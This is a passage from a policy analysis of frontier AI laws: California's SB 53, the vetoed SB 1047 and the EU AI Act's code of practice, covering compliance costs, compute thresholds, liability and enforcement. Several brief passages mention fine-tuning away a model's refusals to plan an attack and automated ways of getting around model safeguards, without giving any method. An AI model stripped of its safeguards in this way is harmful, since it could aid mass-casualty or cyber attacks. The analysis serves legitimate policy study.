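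SB 53 may add little cost for the companies it covers now. Anthropic wrote to the legislature that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as examples. Anthropic supported the bill, so it had a reason to describe compliance as cheap. But METR lists twelve companies with safety policies, which began as voluntary commitments, and that list is independent evidence that the practice was common.

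If developers would have run the same tests anyway, the law adds little cost but also prevents little harm, so h falls along with c. Supporters who cite the low cost of a law that only describes what the leading companies already do must therefore accept that its benefit is small too.

Anthropic warned in its letter that voluntary practice might not last, because without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. On this view, the law's main effect is to stop companies from dropping what they already do. Its added cost would be close to zero in the first year. Both that cost and the harm avoided would rise later, as competition gave companies more reason to spend less. A survey of first-year compliance budgets would miss both increases.

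The cost a law adds also depends on what earlier laws already require of the developer. Once a large developer has written a framework for California, New York's law adds only the shorter deadline, a disclosure statement, a share of the state's expenses and some legal advice. Counting the whole framework as a cost of New York's law would give an estimate far too high for that company, though about right for a developer that did no business in California.

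### Small and large developers

Writing a safety framework takes some minimum amount of work whatever the company's size, so compliance is likely to take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. The higher estimate based on Claude's answer, $450,300, is 0.23 percent of annual revenue for the developer with $200 million, 0.09 percent for one with $500 million, and less than 0.001 percent for one with $50 billion.

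Small companies may also pay more for each hour of work. Rinehart observes that official estimates assume a company's own staff will do the work, although many small businesses have to hire outsiders. The official rate for a software developer in the California analysis was $91.14 an hour, less than a quarter of the $395 contract rate. But a large company may need more hours. The Chamber's list of teams describes a big organisation, whereas at a start-up the same few people might run the computers, train the model and test it.

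The think tank Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argues that it is hard to establish who owns and possesses an openly developed model's weights when contributors work informally and in several countries. This would be a serious problem for a volunteer project, but few such projects can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. A company such as Meta that trains a model itself and then publishes the weights can easily say who trained it, although it cannot list everyone who has a copy.

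The American laws protect most small companies from these costs. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a business that only uses, hosts or builds on another company's model is not a frontier developer under New York's law. A company that trains a frontier model has only the lighter duties if its revenue is below $500 million. The EU has no revenue floor for systemic-risk models, so a small developer above 10^25 FLOP has to pay for evaluations and security as well as paperwork.

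A lower threshold is therefore likely to cost more per additional developer than the averages suggest. The companies it brings in would tend to be smaller than those already covered, and fewer would have a safety team or a published framework to build on. Almost all of their compliance costs would be spending they would not otherwise have made. A legislature considering a threshold below 10^26 operations needs an estimate for those companies in particular, since Anthropic's or OpenAI's compliance budget would be a poor guide to their costs.

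## The claims made in the fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that it would burden these smaller companies, and even people who only modified someone else's model. Supporters replied that it would affect a few large developers and cost them little. The bill kept changing while they argued. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between early June and late August, so a claim that was true of one version could be false of the next.

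The main duties changed less. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. The bill covered a new model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million.

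### Startups and the cost threshold

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to the bill in a 2 August letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, so it knew the industry well but also had money at stake. It claimed that even early-stage startups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs, and offered as evidence that many of them had raised well over that amount from investors.

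But the bill counted only the compute used to train a single model, priced at average cloud rates. A startup could raise $150 million, spend $50 million on staff and data and put the rest into five training runs of $20 million each, and none of its models would be close to the bill's cost threshold. To be covered, a model also had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis from June, estimates that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that. As far as outsiders knew, no company, whether a startup or Google, had yet trained a covered model.

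The letter also claims that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill's version at the time dated from 3 July, and the clauses the letter quotes from it on modified models match the text in the committee's June analysis. That text placed the duties on the developer, defined as whoever trained the original model or fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. It classified lightly modified copies as "covered model derivatives", with no minimum amount of compute, so a startup that adapted a covered model using $50,000 of compute would have made a derivative without becoming a developer.

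Andreessen Horowitz was right that the fine-tuning test had no minimum cost in dollars. But reaching its threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million at the earlier example's assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, so a small company was unlikely to do so by accident.

The firm's third claim was that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year". It counted three models already over the threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But it used a threshold of 3 × 10^25, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The three companies had trained these models from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 and the correct starting count was zero. A year later, outsiders knew of two or three models above 10^26. The firm's growth forecast was reasonable for the 3 × 10^25 threshold,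 since Epoch AI later estimated that at least eight models exceeded it by mid-2025.

The letter also argues that cheaper computing made it "a virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover many startups. But because of the $100 million condition, cheaper computing would have caused the bill to cover fewer models. In the earlier example, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If prices fell by 30 percent, the same run would cost $98 million and the bill would not cover the model, however capable it was.

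The $100 million condition protected startups but also weakened the bill. The committee noted that, starting in 2027, the state agency could change the compute threshold but not the dollar figure. If models trained with 10^26 operations became both cheap and dangerous, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover them. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, expected a 10^26 run to cost less than $100 million by January 2027. If so, the agency could have raised the effective threshold from then on but not lowered it. The condition reduced over-inclusion in 2024, but it would have caused more under-inclusion each year as training costs fell.

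Andreessen Horowitz compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, which set limits on computer speed that a modern phone would exceed. This is a fair warning about any fixed threshold. SB 1047 provided for yearly updates to deal with this. The firm objected that the updates gave the agency too much discretion and came with no "requirements or guardrails", but the June text did require the agency to consider how much compute dangerous models had used, look at similar federal thresholds and take input from industry, academics and open-source developers.

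### The August amendments

On 15 August, Wiener accepted a large set of amendments. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, presents the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a response to industry, academic and open-source critics. The table compares the June text with the version that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

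| Subject | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning another company's covered model | Makes the fine-tuner a developer at 3 × 10^25 operations | Also requires more than $10 million in compute |
| Yearly filing on the model's risks | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
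| Civil penalties | Not limited to violations that cause harm | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Ability to shut down | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Main regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |

The $10 million floor for fine-tuning would have made little difference at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations already cost about four times as much. It would have mattered more later, because the agency could have lowered the compute figure for fine-tuning, but only the legislature could have changed the $10 million.

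The bill did once contain a perjury clause. Andreessen Horowitz complained that company officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements, such as how much harm their model might cause, and could face prosecution for leaving out some unlikely disaster. The letter concedes that perjury in California requires willfulness, so an honest mistake would probably not have been a crime. Calvin says the amended bill created no new criminal liability, although existing law on false documents still applied.

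The firm had also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the filings less informative. Companies would still have had some incentive to do this after the change, because the final bill required a yearly assessment of the "nature and magnitude" of possible critical harms.

The change to civil penalties was probably more valuable to a small developer. A company that spent $150 million on a covered training run would face a maximum penalty of $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, which is a lot if its annual revenue is $200 million. Under the final text, a late filing that neither harmed nor threatened anyone could not lead to such a penalty.

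The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to comply before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) called this power narrower than before but "still a vector for overreach". It estimated that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the version it had asked for in July. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also acknowledged the improvements, but wrote on 19 August that the bill's basic construction still had substantial problems.

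### Responsibility for modified copies

After the amendments, the hardest objection to settle concerned open-weight models. Opponents argued that a company that publishes a model's weights cannot foresee or block every misuse, so it should not be held responsible for copies it no longer controls. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable.

Critics had good reason to worry about early versions of the bill. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, a model's "hazardous capability" included abilities that appeared only after someone fine-tuned or otherwise modified it. The June text made a developer responsible for copies that others fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute needed for a model to be covered.

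The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of such copies. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's original training. OpenAI said its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens. The original training used 65 million times as much text, so a modification far below the legal limit could alter a model. If a model already has the knowledge to design a weapon, an attacker may only need to make it stop refusing, though these figures don't prove that 100 examples could teach a model to design one.

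The final bill held the original developer responsible only if its model caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and required reasonable care instead of assurance. Suppose a company publishes a covered model that refuses to help with dangerous viruses. Someone spends $5,000 on fine-tuning to remove the refusals, then uses the model to plan an attack. The company's liability would depend on how much the model contributed and what precautions the company took before publishing it. If the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, Calvin says, the company would not be liable. It also would not be liable for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

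But the wording left a gap. Under the final text, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that makes the $5,000 version neither a covered model nor a derivative. Thezvi nevertheless reads the bill as making the original developer responsible for all cheaper fine-tunes. Calvin explains only that whoever did the cheap fine-tuning would have no duties. A court following the literal wording might have found that nobody had direct duties for the copies that worried people most.

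The original developer's protocol would still have had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the possibility that someone could use the model to create a dangerous one. A developer could check for this before release by fine-tuning its own model as an attacker would and testing the result. If the modified model proved dangerous, the company might have had to keep the weights private, because the final bill would have banned release where the model or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk.

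Developers could have complied, but for some models that could have meant giving up open release. The bill was meant to prevent the release of dangerous models, but no developer can test every modification, and a cautious one might have withheld a safe model because it couldn't be sure the model was safe. The loss would have fallen largely on outside researchers and small companies that build on open models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in August 2024 that the bill's penalties and restrictions on open-source development would harm innovation across the country, according to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

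The shutdown rule was less of a threat to open models than many critics believed. Andreessen Horowitz read the July version as requiring developers to be able to shut down even covered models they didn't control. The wording allowed that reading, but it also counted unmodified copies as derivatives and exempted derivatives outside the developer's control. The final text removed the ambiguity. Thezvi points out that this leaves a safety problem, since nobody could shut down every copy of an open model that proved dangerous.

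In August 2024, this dispute was entirely about future models. The largest open model that Andreessen Horowitz named, Llama 3.1 405B, was well below the threshold. The bill would probably not have covered the Chinese open-weight models that came close to the frontier in hacking tests in 2026 either. SB 1047 might have discouraged a few very large open releases without covering the open models that now cause the most concern.

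### The forecast that companies would leave

Opponents also predicted damage to California's economy. *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a report by the consultancy Encina Advisors dated 12 August 2024, concludes that "substantial portions" of the state's AI-related industries would close or move away. The California Chamber of Commerce publicised this conclusion after the bill was amended on 15 August, although Encina had analysed the earlier version.

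The report calls the potential loss difficult to quantify and gives no estimate of it. Its figures describe the size of the industry:

- California had 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies on a list by *Forbes*.
- AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area received $27.4 billion from investors in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the world total.
- One "AI-related" industry employed 111,259 people in California and generated about $1.86 billion in state income tax.

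The last figure comes from an official category for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, which includes OpenAI and Anthropic but also many laboratories unrelated to AI, so it does not measure AI employment. The report also says that California's capital gains tax revenue rose by 32 percent over ten years, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion. The correct increase is 132 percent, and the Chamber repeated the mistake.

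To turn these figures into a forecast, Encina would have needed to estimate how many companies the bill covered, what it would cost them and how many would leave because of it. California would have lost roughly $19 million a year in income tax if 1 percent of the workers in that category had left, and $186 million if 10 percent had. The report gives no reason to think either loss was more likely than none. Any loss of state tax revenue would also overstate the cost to society, because a researcher who moves from San Francisco to Austin still does research and pays federal taxes.

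Encina expected companies to leave because they would be unsure whether they were liable. For startups, Encina relied on a question-and-answer article in which Andreessen Horowitz asked whether the $100 million threshold included salaries and the cost of acquiring data. The bill counted only the cost of computing power. Encina's argument was stronger for large developers. Researchers had found automated ways to get around the safeguards of several leading models, so a developer might not be able to affirm that no unreasonable risk remained. The change to "reasonable care" a few days later reduced this problem but did not remove it.

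Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers could escape the bill by leaving California, because it could not regulate them outside the state, but the firm's letter indicates that Wiener disagreed. If he was right, a company would have gained little by moving unless it also gave up its California customers.

The letter does offer some evidence of how companies respond to regulation, reporting that Meta and Apple had recently decided to withhold AI products from the European Union because of its rules. This supports a fear of delayed releases more than a fear of relocation, since a company can withhold a product from a market without moving staff. The article it cites on Apple also concerns the EU's law on large technology companies, not its AI Act. As evidence that California was already losing business, the letter notes that the state ranked ninth in the country for new technology businesses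 in 2023. By Encina's figures, Bay Area startups attracted more than half of the world's AI startup funding that year, so California's reputation for regulation had not deterred those investors.

### The supporters' case

The Assembly committee wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" because they applied only to models costing over $100 million, resembled national and international guidelines, and matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Senator Wiener's office called the bill "light touch" on the same grounds. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described the bill as the bare minimum for effective regulation and noted that developers would not need a licence.

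None of this was an estimate of cost, and a bill that only repeated existing practice would have prevented little harm. Anthropic explained better what the bill would add. It said that some developers still had no safety protocol, others were vague about theirs, and no rule stopped a company from misleading people about its protocol or test results. The bill would also have made the quality of a company's protocol relevant in court after a disaster, which Anthropic expected to encourage better precautions.

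Anthropic's judgement carries some weight because it expected the bill to apply to companies like itself. In its letter of 21 August to Newsom, it worried about unclear rules for auditors, short deadlines for reporting incidents and whistleblower protections that people might abuse. It still said that the burden was feasible and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. Other large developers were less supportive. ThePrint reported that OpenAI preferred federal regulation and that Google and Meta had expressed concerns, with Meta saying that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. Anthropic may have found the burden easier to accept because it already had a protocol.

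The committee was more candid about the threshold than about the cost. It accepted that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day cause a critical harm, and that one trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. It wrote that rigorously testing 10^26-operation models might make no sense in five years if far larger models existed, so it wanted an agency to update the threshold.

Yet it also removed the bill's only way of correcting over-inclusion for an individual model. Earlier versions had a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capability. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model it has not yet trained. The committee could have delayed the decision until after training and testing, but it abolished the exemption on the grounds that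 the whole bill rested on the assumption that models above the threshold were risky. A developer whose model tested as safe would still have had to pay for yearly audits and reviews.

### The veto

Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote in his veto message that "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered (under-inclusion). He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them (over-inclusion).

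If a law misses small models, that is normally a reason to extend it. In the earlier invented example, the high threshold costs 8c + 2h and having no law costs 3h, so the incomplete law is better whenever h, the harm it prevents, is greater than 8c, the compliance cost for eight models. Newsom's point about small models would justify a lower threshold or a second trigger for specialised models, but by itself it cannot justify leaving out the large ones.

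He tried to connect the two by warning that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". A law for large models could have done harm if it had led legislators or companies to pay less attention to small ones, but the message contains no evidence that this would have happened. The state could also have reduced the risk by saying clearly which models the law left out.

Newsom's complaint about basic functions is a more direct argument against the bill. He wanted the law to consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Such a law might suit harms like unfair hiring, but it doesn't suit mass-casualty attacks. The same general-purpose model can summarise emails for one customer and help another plan a cyberattack, so a harmless use doesn't show that the model is safe. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by thezvi, objects that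 nobody can enforce limits on use once a company has built an unsafe system.

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state. A year later he signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, leaves out small specialised models. Its lighter duties and revenue floor probably mattered more to his change of mind than the fear of missing dangerous models.

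### What SB 53 can and cannot test

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can check directly whether companies would have left. Its penalties and yearly audits would have begun in January 2026, the same month SB 53 took effect. SB 53 is a limited substitute because it requires much less of developers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that the law sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. It has no mandatory audits. According to an earlier analysis by the committee, SB 53 also does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, unlike SB 1047. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with $15 million under SB 1047 for a first violation involving a $150 million training run.

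Even if California's AI industry does well under SB 53, Encina could still have been right about SB 1047, which was stricter. If companies left because of SB 53, that would be better evidence about SB 1047's effects, because the stricter bill would presumably have driven out at least as many.

The clearest evidence so far on SB 53's effects is that Anthropic and other large developers published or updated their safety frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. A company can do this and still hire elsewhere, postpone a model or cancel a project. It is not yet known whether SB 53 has caused any relocation, delayed release or lost investment.

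Relocation is a poor measure of SB 53's effect. A company that moved its headquarters to Texas would have the same duties, so the law gives it little reason to move. The duties could therefore be expensive to meet even if no company left.

Release dates could be more informative. If a developer released a model in other states months before California and blamed SB 53, that would be good evidence that the law had delayed it. A late release everywhere would be harder to interpret, because developers also hold models back over their own test results, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. A safety framework may in turn be the reason they ran those tests.

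Encina's figure of 52.6 percent for 2023 is a starting point for measuring effects on investment. A fall in the Bay Area's share of AI funding after SB 53 would be a warning sign, but a few very large deals can move the share in either direction, and most AI startups never train a model near 10^26 operations. Researchers would need to compare startups that expected to cross the threshold with similar ones that did not expect to. They would also need to examine the months before January 2026, since investors could have reacted as soon as Newsom signed the law. Comparisons between states will become harder once similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect.

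## The claims made over the EU code of practice

Ten months after Newsom's veto, companies and officials in Europe had a similar argument over a law that had already passed. The EU's AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market. The dispute was about a voluntary code of practice, from July 2025, that describes one way to comply. Some companies objected to the code, the Act and the copyright rules together, so their statements are easy to mistake for criticism of the compute threshold.

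### A voluntary code for a binding law

The Act states the extra duties for systemic-risk models only briefly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists model evaluation among the duties of a provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market), but does not specify how much testing is enough or who should do it. Independent experts wrote the code to fill in such details. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

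The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the code, cover who has duties under the Act. They do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The code's transparency and copyright chapters concern all general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, that normally means a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather is too narrow to qualify, even at 10^24 FLOP. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold, then raised it to 10^23 FLOP. Several models below the new threshold came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which the Commission considered unrepresentative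 of what the Act should cover.

The safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, so a company can have copyright duties for a model trained with a hundredth of the compute that triggers safety duties.

### What the safety chapter requires

Suppose the developer planning a run of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP signs the safety chapter and intends to sell its model in Europe. It would have to do the following:

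1. Before the main training run, the company estimates its total compute. Since the run will pass 10^25 FLOP, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. It gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it made the estimate.
2. Within four weeks of notifying, it writes a safety framework that describes how it will assess risks, how much risk it would accept and who is responsible. It sends a full copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
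3. It works out how the model could cause large-scale harm. It always has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
4. It tests the model for each risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators have to take part, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already passed an assessment or the company cannot find anyone qualified.
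5. It compares the results with the limits in its framework. If a risk is too high, it adds safeguards and tests again, or holds the model back.
6. It protects the model's weights from theft and sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for releasing the model.
7. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

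Unlike California's SB 53, the European code specifies the main risks and the steps to follow, but each company still sets its own limit on acceptable risk. Two companies with equally dangerous models could follow all seven steps and reach opposite decisions about release.

Smaller firms mostly get help rather than exemptions. They can ask the AI Office for support, for example in arranging outside evaluations, and can comply in simpler ways where the code allows it. If a model is no riskier than one already on the market, its developer can also reuse some of the earlier analysis, whatever the developer's size. But the EU has no revenue floor, so the example company would have much more to do in Europe than in California.

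### When modifying a model creates duties

Most companies adapt existing models instead of training their own, and the Commission did not want to treat each of them as a new provider. A spokesperson told The Stack that a business making a small modification "should not be unduly burdened" with all of the obligations. The guidelines therefore treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

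A company often cannot know how much compute another developer used. In that case, the guidelines substitute a fixed amount, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives this amount as a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The table applies these rules at the earlier example's price of $2 an hour per chip.

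| Original model | Compute for the original | Compute at which a modifier becomes a provider | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | $18 million |
| Grok-3, if xAI published the weights | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | $213 million |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |
| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | $46,000 |

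Under these figures, almost no business that fine-tunes a model would meet the test for becoming a provider. Oddly, neither would someone who put 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP into modifying a model as large as Grok-3. That is more compute than the example company's whole training run and 14 times the systemic-risk threshold. The one-third rule is only an indication, so the Commission could decide such a case differently.

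A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own changes and the data it added, while one that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on the full set of safety duties, including notification.

This is clearer than the American state laws, under which a company that lightly modifies a very large model might count as a frontier developer. But the EU threshold is under-inclusive. A company that removed a model's refusals with a little fine-tuning, a central worry in the dispute over SB 1047, would fall far below it. A rule strict enough to cover that company would also cover a hospital that fine-tuned the same model on its own records.

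When a provider develops new versions of its own model, the Commission treats them all as the same model, provided that they come from the same main training run. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so they would probably count as one model. The provider has to update its risk assessment as the model changes, but does not need to start a new one for each release.

### The complaints and what they were about

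The best-known protest came on 3 July 2025, a week before the Commission published the final code. The chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. They complained that the rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. They wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants.

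Most of these companies use AI or build it into products. Of the four named above, only Mistral is on Epoch AI's list of developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, so for the others the letter was mainly about the wider Act. The EU later gave them part of what they wanted. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule, and Mistral signed the code.

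Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, the day the guidelines came out, that the company would not sign the code. He wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He also predicted that it would throttle the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them, and he cited the chief executives' letter in support. But the letter asked for a delay to the Act, while Meta was rejecting a voluntary way of complying with it and kept the same legal duties without signing.

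xAI split its answer. It signed the safety chapter and rejected the other two, saying that parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions overreached. It will have to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI had carried out the two largest known training runs, so it had as much reason as anyone to object to safety duties triggered by compute. It objected to the rest instead.

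Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that exposed trade secrets could harm European AI development. Anthropic was more positive, and said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, principles it had long supported. The day after the code appeared, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign, and presented this as part of its plans to expand in Europe.

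| Complaint | Who made it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The rules overlap, are too complex and need a two-year pause | European chief executives | The wider Act, including high-risk applications |
| The code is legally uncertain and goes beyond the Act | Meta | The duties, as the code describes them |
| The copyright provisions overreach | xAI | Copyright |
| The rules depart from EU copyright law | Google | Copyright |
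| Approvals will be slower and trade secrets will leak | Google | The duties |

None of these complaints was that 10^25 FLOP is the wrong threshold, whereas in California Andreessen Horowitz attacked the threshold directly. The European complaints concern c, the compliance cost per model in the formula for a misplaced line, so they aren't evidence that the threshold covers too many models. Some concern costs that fall on companies far below the systemic-risk threshold.

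Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has some basis, for example on external testing, although Kaplan's post did not list the measures he meant. The Commission's summary of the Act's duties includes adversarial testing, meaning attempts to make the model misbehave, but no requirement that outsiders do it. The Act's preamble presents external testing as an alternative to internal testing, whereas the code makes it the normal practice. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, nevertheless said that using external experts to test very capable models was an obligation under the AI Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

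If the Commission applies that view to all companies, those that refused the code will have to meet some of its requirements anyway. Kaplan would then be right that the code extends the law, but refusing to sign would have gained Meta very little.

### Who signed, and what signing saves

In September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had accepted the safety chapter but not the whole code. Only four of the 21 (Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) are among the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list. The other 17 include Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and many smaller firms, and the safety chapter is probably irrelevant to most of them at present. With xAI, five of the 12 developers have accepted the safety chapter, and those five made 23 of the 33 models on the list. The other seven (Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia and Zhipu)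 have not accepted it. Neither has DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro is too close to the threshold to classify.

The developers of the Chinese open-weight models that came close to the frontier in hacking tests are therefore outside the code, though the Act may still apply to them.

The Commission claims that signing reduces a company's administrative burden and gives it more legal certainty. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Virkkunen's description of the code as a "clear, collaborative route to compliance". The Commission is comparing signing with other ways of complying, not with having no law. A signatory can follow a known list of measures, while a company that refuses to sign has to design its own and defend them. The claim is plausible, but the Commission gave no figure for the saving, and the claim doesn't cover the cost of the duties themselves.

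Signatories got one definite benefit. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them so that their models could reach the European market without delay. This arrangement ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission began to enforce the duties in full.

The companies' decisions on whether to sign are weak evidence of what the code costs. Google signed despite complaints much like Meta's, which suggests that it expected signing to cost less than not signing, or to help its relations with Brussels. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, so they had less to add. These decisions don't show what the code would cost a smaller developer without a safety framework or safety team.

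Outsiders can see only part of what signatories produce. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies submit their frameworks, model reports and incident reports through a confidential platform. Non-signatories use the same platform to explain how they intend to comply. Some companies also publish a framework, including Meta, which refused to sign the code but still does some of what it recommends.

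### No known attempt to rebut the presumption

No company is publicly known to have tried to rebut the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission has not announced a decision on any such attempt. Notifications are confidential, so an unsuccessful attempt could easily remain secret.

The procedure itself is discouraging. The provider has to prove that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and must submit its arguments and actual or forecast test scores with its notification. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the provider has to notify it again after any substantial change in the facts. Safeguards don't count, because the Commission considers that a model that refuses dangerous requests still poses the risk its safeguards are meant to reduce. Weak models can therefore use this route, but powerful ones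 usually can't, even with good safeguards.

A company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training would also face a commercial obstacle, because it would have to argue officially that its new model is well behind the competition.

Providers of older models have a better case for rebuttal. The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a standard that rises with the frontier, so Meta could argue that Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, no longer comes close. But Meta and the other developers on Epoch AI's list have not needed to hurry, because their listed models are old enough to have until August 2027 to comply. The absence of known rebuttals by December 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the threshold covers the right models. If providers of obsolete models still have not attempted a rebuttal as that deadline approaches, it will more likely be because the duties are a small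 burden for an old model or because the procedure is not worth the trouble.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine companies. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict access to a model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

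There were two sets of requests. According to Mondaq, one concerned compliance with copyright rules and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests.

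By number of companies, the first round of enforcement was mostly about transparency and copyright. The companies in this larger group had avoided informal talks, which modestly supports the claim that cooperation saves work. OpenAI and Anthropic still faced questions about safety despite having signed the code.

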